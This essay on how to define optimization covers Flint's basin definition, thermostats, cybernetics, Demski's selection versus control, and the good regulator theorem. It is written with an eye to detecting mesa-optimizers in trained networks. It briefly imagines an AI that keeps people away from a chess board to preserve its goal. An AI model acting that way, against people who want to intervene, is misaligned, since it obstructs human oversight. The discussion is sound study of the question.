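The researcher from Johns Hopkins thought that Flint had reached this verdict by choosing a convenient basin. Suppose a bottle in a sealed room has a special cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Molecules in the room bounce around until each one eventually hits the cap and gets trapped. If the basin is again the set of states with all the water inside, this cap fails for the same reason as an ordinary one. If the basin is every arrangement of water in the room, it passes, although the cap behaves the same way in both descriptions. With a 1-litre bottle in a 30-cubic-metre room, the volume each molecule can occupy shrinks by a factor of about 30,000, or 15 bits.

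This objection works against the way Flint set up the example, but the setup is easy to fix by deriving the basin from the system instead of having the analyst choose it. Once someone has specified the configuration space, the dynamics and the target set, the basin is every state from which the system ends up in the target. For an ordinary cap, these are the states with the water already inside, and for the one-way cap, the basin covers the whole room. The researcher similarly suggested starting with a set larger than the target and letting the system's behaviour determine the basin. Flint accepted a case similar to the one-way cap in reply to another commenter, agreeing that a container built to evaporate water poured anywhere into it and condense it in the centre would be an optimizing system.

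A different commenter described a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which loses interest once anyone has disturbed the pieces. Here too the basin is the same as the target, so the AI gets zero bits, like the cap. Yet it might do a lot to keep people away from the board. The definition can distinguish the AI from the cap if the analyst chooses a narrower target, in which the pieces are in position and nobody is about to touch them. From a state with a vandal in the room, the AI would tend to bring about a state without one, whereas a bottle cap does nothing to stop a person who is about to unscrew it.

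The analyst still has to choose the target set, and some choices make a bottle cap an optimizing system. A plastic cap springs back after a slight squeeze. If the target is the cap's normal shape, the basin includes all the slightly squashed shapes, and the cap meets the definition. Flint's verdict therefore applies to the cap only as a means of keeping water in a bottle. One commenter argued that whether a system seems to optimize depends mostly on whether the observer sees its target set as a natural class. The commenter added that observers get their sense of what is natural from a world already full of systems built around particular ideas of it.

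### Padding, metal bars and black holes

Adding irrelevant variables to the configuration space can also inflate the measure. Suppose we add ten dummy variables to any system, each of which can be 0 or 1, with a rule that resets them all to 0 at every step. They can start in 1,024 different combinations but always end in the same one, so the basin becomes 1,024 times larger while the target stays the same size. The system gains 10 bits even though its original behavior hasn't changed. The commenter who raised this problem also gave a less artificial example. A program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero gets 8 bits if the variable is 8 bits long and 64 if it is 64 bits long.

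The same commenter suggested using Occam's razor to choose the simplest adequate configuration space, but expected the result to depend on what each observer considered simple. Ideally, any two observers would agree to within a fixed constant. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, has such a guarantee, but the commenter thought it might be impossible here. Flint insists that the states be those of a physical system, which partly helps because it rules out variables that exist only in the analyst's notation. A computer with ten real memory cells that it keeps resetting would still get its 10 bits, and perhaps it should, because something in the computer does force those cells to zero.

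Other objections involve ordinary physical systems that meet the definition too easily. If someone heats one end of a metal bar and leaves it alone, the temperature evens out. The basin contains every pattern of temperatures that doesn't vaporize the bar, and the target contains only the uniform ones. Cutting a small piece off the bar wouldn't stop the temperature from evening out, whereas removing a small piece from an AI's computer might disable it, so on this comparison the bar is more robust. A large black hole in the middle of a galaxy draws in more and more of the matter around it. Flint agreed that the galaxy would be an optimizing system and compared it to a ball rolling down a hill. He conceded that the definition was not yet a good account of agency, since a black hole doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles.

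The commenter who proposed the metal bar was worried about the consequences for AI. Someone examining a program might find that it tends to keep some simple quantity, such as the average size of a network's weights, within a certain range. The definition would count this as optimization, along with many similar regularities, and the examiner would have to decide which were worth worrying about. The definition therefore doesn't determine how many optimizers a program contains until somebody has listed the quantities that matter.

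### Narrowing and the laws of physics

Taking the configuration space to be the complete physical state raises a more basic difficulty. Liouville's theorem, a result in classical mechanics, applies to isolated systems described by the position and momentum of every particle. Each possible state is a point in a space with a very large number of dimensions, called phase space. The theorem is that if we follow all the points in any region of this space forward in time, the region may stretch and fold, but its volume never changes.

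Therefore no such system can meet Flint's definition. Suppose every state in a basin B of finite volume had reached the target set A by time T. Then f_T(B) would fit inside A, so its volume would be at most μ(A). But its volume is still μ(B) by Liouville's theorem, so μ(B) ≤ μ(A). This contradicts the definition, which requires A to be smaller than B.

Without friction or air resistance, the ball in the valley would roll down one side and up the other to the same height for ever. It settles only because friction turns its energy of motion into heat, which spreads among the molecules of the ball, the ground and the air. As calculated above, the range of the ball's own positions and velocities narrows by a factor of 10,000, so the possible states of those molecules must spread over at least 10,000 times as much volume. The actual spread is far greater. A 100-gram ball that comes to rest 10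 centimetres lower gives off about a tenth of a joule, which at room temperature increases disorder by roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ bits, compared with the minimum of 13.3 bits.

Narrowing therefore appears only in some of the variables, while the disorder goes into others. A passive one-way cap can't exist, because it would squeeze the water's possible states into a smaller volume without exporting any disorder. A real flap small enough to respond to single molecules would jiggle with heat, and would soon let as many out as in. The device with the condenser can work because it gives off heat. Resetting the ten memory cells also gives off heat, at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature for each cell whose contents are unknown.

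One commenter concluded that no closed physical system is an optimizing system. When a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores, the box looks like it is converging on a target. But its total entropy rises, meaning that more microscopic arrangements match its final condition than its initial one. The commenter thought one might be able to choose a configuration space in which the mushroom is the special condition, but saw no rigorous way to do so.

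This objection succeeds against the essay's wording, because Flint defines an optimizing system as physically closed and describes its states as arrangements of atoms. Flint considered a related problem, that everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays into a uniform gas, and proposed two refinements. The analyst could assume an outside source of power, or could require only that the system tend towards its target up to some time T. A source of power, together with somewhere to get rid of heat, answers the Liouville argument, since the system is then no longer isolated. A time limit alone does not, because the proof above applies at any T. In practice, though, nobody who calls the ball an optimizing system is talking about the air molecules, and the definition works for the ball's own position and velocity. But "optimizing system" then describes a system together with a choice of variables.

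Flint also applied the definition to the whole universe, which tends towards maximum entropy. Flint concluded that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all possible arrangements of its matter already have close to maximum entropy, which makes the target almost as large as the basin. The researcher from Johns Hopkins objected that a system which gets nearly everything in its basin into its target should count as a strong optimizer. That seems to confuse reliability with difficulty, since a system can easily reach a target that fills most of its basin.

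Ergodic systems are even harder to describe in terms of basins. In an ergodic system, almost every trajectory eventually spends time in each region in proportion to the region's size, so a target that fills 1% of the space gets 1% of the time from almost any starting point. *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* concludes that nothing can optimize the state if the state space necessarily gets all mixed up. Yet people and trees exist in a world whose physical laws are often ergodic, so *Defining optimization* suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory. Flint's time limit is useful here because it lets a system count as optimizing for a while.

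### Goals without a target set

A person who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because whatever speed they reach, they will try to go faster. Several commenters therefore wanted to replace the target set with a utility function or an ordering of states, so that a system would be optimizing if it kept moving to higher-ranked states despite perturbations. This definition would also cover an AI that reliably produces a world with a great many dogs but never quite reaches the maximum.

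Flint agreed that the definition couldn't handle systems that move in a direction without a destination, but worried that using orderings would make every system count as an optimizing system, because we can always invent an ordering that a given system moves up. One might require the ordering to have a short description, but Flint thought this "quite dicey".

The commenter who had raised the example of speed wasn't sure that every system would qualify as an optimizing system. If an otherwise empty universe contained a box with a rock in it, and someone moved the rock out of the box, the rock would stay where it was put. The only ordering that fits is one that ranks all states equally, which is as trivial as a target set containing every state. Flint accepted this and asked whether anyone knew of a measure under which such a flat ordering would count for almost nothing. The satellite is another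 counterexample, because in an ideal orbit it returns to exactly the state it started from and so can't have been climbing any ordering on the way round. Flint's fear was therefore exaggerated, though under an ordering by entropy nearly everything that wears down, cools or spreads out would still qualify.

Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* comes close to supplying it. It keeps Yudkowsky's score for a single state but subtracts the score of the state from which the system started. If p(x) is the default probability of being in a state at least as good as x, then moving from x to y counts as

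log₂(p(x) / p(y)) bits.

Suppose that lower positions in the valley are better, that all positions in the lowest centimetre are equally good, and that every position is equally likely by default. A ball that starts at the edge has p(x) = 1 and ends with p(y) = 0.01, so it scores the full 6.6 bits. A ball that starts halfway between the edge and the lowest point scores 5.6 bits, and one that starts at the bottom scores zero. The average over starting positions is about 5.2 bits. A bottle cap scores zero under the same formula, because the water is inside the bottle both before and after. If states are ordered by entropy, a system that starts near equilibrium scores almost zero, because nearly all the probability is already at the top of the ordering.

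The measure is still relative to what the analyst expects. In Altair's example, space probes land on a cloud-covered planet, roll surprisingly far and gather in groups because the surface is covered in craters. The bits come from comparing this with a planet where probes stay roughly where they land. Someone who already knew about the craters would not be surprised by the result.

Altair's framework also takes the ordering as an input, so it allows orderings chosen after the fact, like the trivial objectives of bottle caps and bricks. Altair considers this a solved problem. The range of starting points in Flint's definition gives some protection against such orderings, because an ordering made up to fit one ball's path from the left side of the valley gives no reason to expect that a ball released on the right will end up in the same place.

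*A Framework for Objective-Driven Dynamical Stochastic Fields* (2025) avoids the problem by giving the system an objective from the start. Its field moves at random between a finite number of configurations and receives a signal about how good each step is. Each entity in the field evolves to minimize its own objective value, which is a long-run average. This average always exists because the number of configurations is finite. Starting with a given objective is convenient for someone designing a system to solve machine learning tasks, but it doesn't help someone who has found an unfamiliar system and wants to know whether it optimizes anything.

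### Attractors and agents

Kosoy writes in a review that the definition is not especially new. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a wide variety of starting points and stays close to after a slight disturbance. Flint had noted the resemblance but wondered whether the theory covers systems that converge along some dimensions and not others. Kosoy replied that this is completely standard. One small difference is that mathematicians would usually say the ball's attractor is the lowest point, not the centimetre around it, which confirms that Flint's looser target is partly the analyst's choice.

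If the definition is an old one, its value must come mainly from its applications. Kosoy's main complaint about these was that the definition leaves out learning, an essential property of AI. An agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds towards an outcome, without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A theory of "optimization risks" that ignored this would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because the climate would be optimizing for a higher temperature. These dangers have little in common with AI and need different solutions. Kosoy also noted that Flint gave no example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, although the essay claims that such systems form an important class.

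Dovetail, the research group that Altair belongs to, accepts the consequence that Kosoy found unhelpful. Its wiki counts attractors as optimizers, and Altair describes the wiki in *About this wiki* as a statement of the group's opinions. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive, and that a very simple system with an attractor is neither. The group considers these systems boring optimizers and agents the interesting ones. In a comment under the *draft introduction to optimization*, Altair argued that the really dangerous AIs will be agents, and that since agents are a type of optimizer, it makes sense to understand the broader class first.

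Dovetail's definition of an optimizing system, unlike Flint's, does not require robustness. Its wiki page *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. Robustness is measured afterwards, and only if the system contains an optimizer in a particular place. A ball that rolls down a slope once would therefore qualify, even if the slightest touch would have sent it elsewhere. Flint's definition would exclude this ball because it could not get back on track after being disturbed.

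Kosoy and Altair disagree mainly about where research should begin. Kosoy would accept that a valley has an attractor, and Altair doesn't think a rolling ball is dangerous. Kosoy's requirement is more useful for someone inspecting a trained network, because it suggests changing the system's surroundings and checking whether it still reaches its target. A wall in the valley stops the ball. The robot gets past the wall, but to count as an agent in Kosoy's sense, it would also have to cope with valleys it knew nothing about.

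## The thermostat and feedback control

An agent in Kosoy's sense has to cope with valleys it knows nothing about, and most machines that keep something steady cannot do this. The thermostat, the most familiar of these machines, measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating.

An unheated room also converges to the outdoor temperature from any starting temperature, and it drifts back if someone warms it for an hour. It therefore meets Flint's definition in the same way as the ball and the metal bar.

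### A room with and without a thermostat

Let T be the temperature of the room and T_out the temperature outside, both in degrees Celsius, and let time run in hours. A simple model of the unheated room is

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out).

The left side is the rate at which the room's temperature changes. If it is 0 degrees outside, a room at 18 degrees starts to cool by 1.8 degrees an hour. After ten hours it is at about 6.6 degrees, and it keeps approaching 0. If it is 10 degrees outside, the room approaches 10.

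Now add a heating system with its dial set to 20, which responds to the gap between the dial and the room:

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + 0.9(20 − T).

The room settles where the two terms cancel, at T = 18 + 0.1 T_out. It settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside and at 19 when it is 10 outside, so a 10-degree change outdoors becomes a 1-degree change indoors. The room also recovers ten times as fast. If an open window has cooled it from 18 degrees to 12 on a freezing day, it is back to 15.8 an hour after someone closes the window, and to 17.7 after three hours.

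Engineers call this proportional control, because the correction is proportional to the error. Many household thermostats just switch the heating on and off, and the model also assumes that the system can cool the room when it is above 20 degrees. With proportional control, the room never quite reaches 20 in cold weather, because at 20 the correction would be zero while heat was still leaking out. A stronger response narrows the gap. Raising the 0.9 to 9.9 makes the room settle at 19.8 degrees when it is freezing outside.

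If outdoor temperatures over a year are spread evenly between −10 and 30 degrees, the heated room stays between 17 and 21, where the unheated room would spend about a tenth of its time. Under the improbability definition, keeping the room in that range scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Under the robust-convergence definition, both rooms are optimizing systems, but the heated one is more robust because a change in the weather moves its resting temperature only a tenth as far. The internal-search definition excludes the thermostat because it contains a target but never compares options.

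### The dial

If the dial is set to S, the room settles at 0.9S + 0.1T_out, so turning the dial from 20 to 25 makes the room 4.5 degrees warmer without any change to the boiler, the walls or the sensor. To warm an unheated room by the same amount, someone would have to change the outside temperature. The thermostat is therefore highly retargetable, meaning that a very small change is enough to make it converge on a different target. The idea dates back to at least 1624, when a letter quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose* credited the inventor Cornelis Drebbel with a furnace that would hold its fire at whatever heat the user wanted.

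Retargetability is a matter of degree. If a marble sits in a bowl shaped like part of a sphere with a radius of 1 metre, tilting the bowl by 1 degree moves the marble's resting place by 1.7 centimetres. But tilting can only move the resting place within the bowl, while turning a thermostat's dial can redirect kilowatts of heat towards any temperature the system can reach. Retargetability matters for safety because a small error in the part of a machine that sets its target can change the outcome it works towards without making it less competent.

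The dial sets the target temperature, but the thermostat regulates the temperature of its sensor, so it controls the room's temperature only while the sensor and the room are equally warm. If someone puts a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off and the room gets cold.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Philosophers and engineers argued about such machines long before AI safety researchers did. One early text, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

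The paper classifies an object's behavior only by how its output relates to its input. Behavior is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to something else. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this definition was vague, and they relied partly on examples. A clock's designer has a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any particular final state. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own. This distinction is close to the one Hubinger and colleagues drew 76 years later between a system's purpose and its goal.

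The paper explains most such behavior by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. In the room model, that distance is 20 − T. A frog's strike at a fly is harder to explain this way because it ends before any signal from the fly could correct it. The paper lists such strikes as purposeful behavior without feedback, but also suggests that all purposeful behavior may be considered to need signals from the goal at some time. The frog does need such a signal before it strikes, since it has to see the fly.

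Feedback can also make errors larger. Suppose a heating system measures the error once an hour and then changes the temperature by 2.5 degrees for each degree of error. A room that is 2 degrees too cold becomes 3 degrees too warm, then 4.5 degrees too cold, and so on. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such swings to those of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When these patients lift a glass of water to their mouths, their hands swing more and more widely until the water spills. They proposed that the cerebellum's main function was to control this kind of feedback.

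Some feedback systems also make predictions, though a thermostat does not. An amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the motion of both the target and the stone.

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the paper in his 1950 *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He pointed out, for example, that if behavior is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a perfectly still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis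 if sensors and mechanical controls steered the car instead of a driver.

The car is a good answer to the objection that machines can't pursue things, but a weaker one to Taylor's doubt about identifying goals, because a car following the man's hat would make the same chase. To find out which the car is following, someone would have to separate the man from the hat, much as Hubinger and colleagues' example separates doors from red things. Tugby notes in *Teleology* (2024) that Rosenblueth and Wiener did not think the designer's intentions settled the matter either, since a complex weapon could turn out to pursue targets that nobody had meant it to hit.

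### Goals that are never reached

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed another objection, which Taylor had also raised, that a system can pursue a goal that does not exist. Scientists may spend years looking for a chemical element that doesn't exist, but they can't receive signals from it or converge on it. The same problem arises when a goal exists but can't be reached. Tugby reports that Scheffler's favourite example was a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. If nobody ever opens the door, the pawing never gets the dog out, and an observer who can use only what actually happens has no reason to call leaving the goal.

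The room model shows that this is a problem for definitions based on convergence. Suppose the boiler can warm the room by at most 0.5 degrees an hour. On a freezing day the room settles at 5 degrees, where it loses 0.5 degrees an hour. It returns to 5 from any starting temperature, so Flint's definition makes 5 degrees the target, even though the dial is set to 20. Bedau makes the same objection more generally in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, arguing that a definition based on persistence assigns the wrong goal to a broken goal-directed system.

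One reply is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances. With a bigger boiler, this room would settle at 18 degrees, close to the setting on the dial. This test works well for thermostats but less well for dogs. Tugby describes a dog that wants to get out but, when someone opens the door, feels the frost on its nose and decides to stay inside. Its goal was to get out, even though it wouldn't leave when it could. We could add the condition that the dog's goal doesn't change, but then the definition of a goal would be circular.

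Another reply, from Frederick Adams in 1979, is that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. In a thermostat this could be the position of the dial, which stays at 20 even if the room never reaches that temperature. Tugby doubts that a thermostat can literally represent anything, because representation seems to require something like a mind. That may be right as philosophy, but an engineer needs only the weaker claim that the dial is a physical part whose position determines the temperature the room would settle at if the boiler were strong enough. Anyone can check this by turning the dial.

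### Nagel's condition

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave a careful version of the cybernetic view in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in lectures in 1977. He described goal-directed behavior as plastic, meaning it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent, meaning it adjusts when something threatens to stop it. One of his examples was the water content of blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it into the blood. Both properties come in degrees, since some systems can compensate for a wider range of changes than others.

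A ball in a bowl and a swinging pendulum are also plastic and persistent, and Nagel saw that if they counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would. He therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The ball fails this condition because, when someone moves it up the side of the bowl, the laws of mechanics fix the force that pushes it back. A Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the flow of steam to an engine, meets the condition because its arms can hang at any angle once it is disconnected, however fast the engine is running. A thermostat also meets it, since the heating can be at any level at any room temperature when the thermostat is disconnected.

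Nagel did not make it clear which variables had to be independent. Bedau tried several readings and found a counterexample to each.

| What must be independent | Problem |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its length changes with the temperature |
| Two restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| Two restoring forces that also work together | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
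| The disturbing and restoring forces | Goal-directed systems in good working order fail, because they keep the two in balance |
| The disturbing and restoring forces, apart from any balance the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl passes, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |

Bedau also considered requiring that the link between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. His counterexample was a pendulum attached to both an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum is complicated, but no more goal-directed than a plain one.

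The reading in the last row is the best one, and Bedau's objection to it is a little unfair. An engine still runs after its governor is disconnected, whereas a marble has nothing to roll in once the bowl is broken. One could therefore require that the rest of the system still work when the correction is removed. But Nagel's condition still fails, because an electromagnet under a pendulum also meets this requirement: the pendulum swings with the current off.

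The 1943 requirement, that a measured error control a separate supply of energy, works better. The marble and Bedau's electromagnet both fail it, because nothing measures the marble's position or adjusts the electromagnet's current. The thermostat, the governor, the torpedo and the float valve in a toilet cistern all meet it, though some people will think the float valve shouldn't count.

One could also regard the ball and the pendulum as goal-directed to a very low degree. Tugby mentions this option and suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have taken it, since they were willing to include a magnetic compass. Flint takes much the same view. Nagel was unsure whether there was always an objective line between goal-directed systems and others. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a passage in which Nagel points out that people once regarded falling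 bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and reclassified them when physics improved.

Bedau concluded that the cybernetic accounts left out value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, but a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the marble would move as before but would be part of a goal-directed system. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, likewise argues that these accounts left out the agent to whom a goal belongs. Both proposals may suit biology, but they work poorly as tests for trained networks. A network that kept collecting useless keys, like the one Barnett described, would benefit nobody. Unless the network had interests of its own, Bedau's view would imply that it had no goal, even though its designers would still have to stop it.

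### Selection and control

Demski revived the subject within AI safety in *Selection vs Control* (2019), which responded to the paper on mesa-optimizers. He argued that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process tries many options, gets a score for each, and keeps the best. Simulated annealing, for example, is an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a solution and checks how good it is. Only the final answer matters, so bad attempts only waste time. A controller gets one attempt, in the world, and corrects as it goes. Each step affects both the result and what the controller can do next.

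A thermostat is a simple controller that can't try the same evening at five heater settings and keep the best result. A heat-seeking missile is more sophisticated. It also follows a single path, but it may contain a simple model of the world that tracks its target. Demski wasn't certain how real missiles work, but supposed that they calculate their course from explicit formulas instead of searching through possible courses. If so, a missile can reason about an objective represented inside it and still not meet the internal-search definition.

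A chess program does both selection and control. During a game it is a controller, because it can't take back a move. But it chooses each move by selection, examining and evaluating a great many possible continuations. Demski noted that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a very powerful controller. The search should be judged by whether it finds moves that score well in the program's own model of the game, and the controller by whether it wins, so a program with a bad model can search very well and still lose.

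This difference makes optimization easier to measure in a selection process than in a controller. The options and scoring rule for a selection process are usually written down, so an analyst can compare the chosen option with a random one. A controller takes only one path, so the analyst has to imagine what else could have happened to say how small a target it hit. That raises the problem of default distributions again.

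Demski had difficulty defining the distinction between selection and control. One candidate was that selection gets perfect feedback on each option and control doesn't, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Another was that earlier choices affect later ones only in control. A counterexample is the kind of problem that the UCB algorithm solves, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Demski regarded this as control because each choice brings a real gain or loss, even though the options stay the same throughout. The candidate he liked best was that every result along the way matters in control, while only the last matters in selection. But this seemed to classify natural selection, one of his main examples of selection, as control.

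He also described a continuum between search and control. If checking an option takes almost no resources, a program can check them all and doesn't need a good way to choose which to try. The more resources each check takes, the better the program's method for choosing the next option has to be. If it can't check any options, it has to get the answer right the first time, as a controller does. A good search algorithm is therefore partly a controller, whose task is to find the answer quickly.

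The 2019 paper counted only selection as optimization. One of its co-authors argued in the comments that when its surroundings change, a system that searches will probably still find something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. He had little confidence in this argument, and acknowledged that the harm comes from behavior. Demski replied that a missile-like controller, with a world model and an objective but no search, might be simple enough for training to find. A method of preventing mesa-optimizers by limiting the computing power available for search would probably not stop such a controller. Trained networks may contain policies like this, or ones as simple as a thermostat's.

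When the right response is known, calculating it or reacting to the error can be better than searching for it. In the room model without feedback, holding the room at exactly 20 degrees takes 0.1(20 − T_out) degrees of heating an hour, which is 2 on a freezing day. A program that tried a thousand heater settings in a simulation would get the same answer more slowly. If someone then leaves a window open and heat leaks out twice as fast, the room falls to 10 degrees with the heating fixed at the planned level. The thermostat holds it at 16.4 without a plan. A planner that kept measuring the room and revising its model could do better than both, but the measuring would make it a controller too.

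A different objection is that the split is in the wrong place. One commenter thought the important question was whether a system runs a search inside or merely behaves as if it were optimizing something, as Flint's optimizing systems do. On this view, every internal search is also an optimizing system, but many optimizing systems contain no search. Another commenter disagreed that every internal search is an optimizing system, because a system that searches within a false model of the world may optimize nothing outside itself. The first replied that the computer's own memory still converges on the answer. That is true, but someone worried about a chess program or a missile wants to know how it affects the world outside the computer.

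Demski's post had already partly anticipated this objection. It ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Selection concerns what happens inside the system, and control concerns how well it does, whatever is inside. The co-author accepted this and matched selection to the paper's "mesa-objective" and control to its "behavioral objective". On this reading, the distinction is compatible with the commenter's.

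### Whether a good regulator needs a model

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem whose conclusion is the title of their paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The theorem seems to show that any controller that works well must contain a model of what it controls. If that were true, a controller's good behavior would at least be evidence about what is inside it.

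In their setting, a system is in one of several states, the regulator makes a response, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The best regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that they have the lowest entropy. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0 or 10 degrees outside, and a regulator can supply heat at 1 or 2 degrees an hour, which keeps the room 10 or 20 degrees warmer than outdoors. A regulator that heats at 2 on cold days and 1 on mild days always gets 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero. One that always heats at 2 gets 20 or 30 degrees with equal probability, so the entropy is 1 bit. One that flips a coin gets 10, 20 or 30 degrees with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the entropy is 1.5 bits.

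The proof generalizes this. A regulator might respond to the same state in different ways. If those responses lead to different outcomes, always using the one whose outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more predictable. If they lead to the same outcome, varying the response adds needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore makes one fixed response to each state.

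Conant and Ashby call this matching of responses to states a model. In the example, the model is a list with two entries, 2 when it is cold and 1 when it is mild. It predicts nothing, and nobody needs to have stored it as a description of the weather. The theorem also assumes that the regulator's response can depend directly on the state of the system. A thermostat has no outdoor sensor, so the weather affects it only through the error it causes indoors. Even so, its heating settles at 1.8 degrees an hour when it is 0 degrees outside and at 0.9 when it is 10, so someone who knew how the room loses heat could work out the outdoor temperature from the heating rate.

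In 2025, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci reworked the idea in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Artificial life researchers had built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seemed to be counterexamples to the 1970 theorem. The new theorem shows that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This covers more cases than the 1970 theorem, but the model is now part of the observer's interpretation rather than a component of the machine. The model may also be trivial, which explains the apparent counterexamples.

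Neither theorem is about search. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* summarized the older one as showing, roughly, that there is always a best possible controller that works by selection. A search could produce the two-entry list, but an engineer could also write it by hand, and the regulator would then only have to look up the answer.

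## The liver, the tree and the question of which part optimizes

In a heated room, it is easy to tell that the thermostat controls the temperature and the boiler only supplies heat, even though the room gets cold if the boiler breaks down. Filan's second counterexample from 2018, his own liver, is a part like the boiler, but in a system that nobody designed.

Without a liver, Filan would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. The liver would therefore count as an optimizer of that balance under a definition based on the difference a system makes. Filan thought it more accurate to say that the liver clears waste from the blood, makes proteins and supplies chemicals needed for digestion.

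### Why the liver is harder to dismiss than the cap

Yudkowsky's restriction excludes the bottle cap because the cap has a very short description as a rigid object, but nobody has a description that short for a liver. Describing Filan's liver as maximizing his income also works surprisingly well. Filan pointed out that if the rest of his body keeps working as it does now, it's hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. Someone who assumed that the liver did whatever was best for Filan's bank balance would correctly predict that it releases sugar when he hasn't eaten and removes poisons.

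Filan conceded that his own list of the liver's functions was the less precise account of its behavior. A commenter didn't see why. This is probably because the list leaves out much of what a liver does, while someone who knew exactly how the rest of the body worked could in principle calculate what the liver should do to keep its owner earning money.

### Looking for the liver's goal

The commenter who called the cap "downstream from an optimizer" hoped that this would cover the liver too. Filan replied that the liver would then be downstream from an optimizer of his income, which is also wrong, because evolution produced the liver and selected for reproduction, not income. Also requiring causal dependence doesn't fully solve this. If Filan drank less alcohol to stay fit for work, the state of his liver would be partly a result of his efforts to earn money, but the liver would still be doing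 the same job.

Filan thought the idea of a subgoal might help, since digestion is a necessary step towards earning money. He also liked that "subgoal" is a computational notion, which might lead to the kind of definition he wanted.

Another commenter suggested looking at the intermediate steps through which the liver has its effects. The liver affects income only by affecting health. If a machine kept Filan equally healthy without a liver, he would earn just as much, so it is better to call the liver a health optimizer. But the liver affects health only through the levels of substances such as ammonia, sugar and proteins in the blood. If we keep tracing its effects this way, the only goal left for the liver is to have exactly the physical effects it has, which is as trivial as the bottle cap's goal of behaving like a bottle cap.

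The commenter therefore added a penalty for complicated goals, and the penalty would depend on what the observer already knew. Someone replied by restating the idea in terms of compression, saying that income is a good summary of what the brain aims at, but health is a better summary of the liver's behavior.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a liver can respond in one of two ways to each of 1,000 conditions, so a plain record of its responses takes 1,000 bits. A description of the liver's goal takes some bits to state, but the responses it predicts don't need to be recorded. For each description, the table adds the bits needed to state it to the bits needed to record the responses it fails to predict.

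| Description | Total for a layperson | Total for a liver specialist |
|---|---|---|
| It helps its owner earn money | 20 + 500 = 520 | 20 + 500 = 520 |
| It keeps its owner healthy | 10 + 500 = 510 | 10 + 500 = 510 |
| It carries out a list of chemical tasks | 600 + 100 = 700 | 60 + 100 = 160 |

The layperson should choose health and the specialist should choose the list, because the specialist already knows what its terms mean. Income is a worse choice than health only because it takes a few more bits to add that earning money requires being healthy. Compression gives a sensible answer here, but it makes the liver's goal depend on the observer's education, and Filan wanted a definition that depended only on the system.

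Another suggestion in the same discussion was that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two possible responses, and respond in ways that tend to increase some objective. The bottle cap fails this test because it senses nothing and has only one response. The liver senses the state of the blood, but this is only weakly related to the bank balance, so the liver would not count as an optimizer of it. The commenter acknowledged that bubbles in boiling water can meet the condition if one says that a bubble has the option of moving away from lower pressure.

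It does suggest a good experiment, though. If Filan's employer cut his pay, he might look for another job, but his liver would not change what it does. If surgeons transplanted the liver into a monk who had taken a vow of poverty, it would keep doing the same work. The experiment separates health from income without relying on what an observer finds simple.

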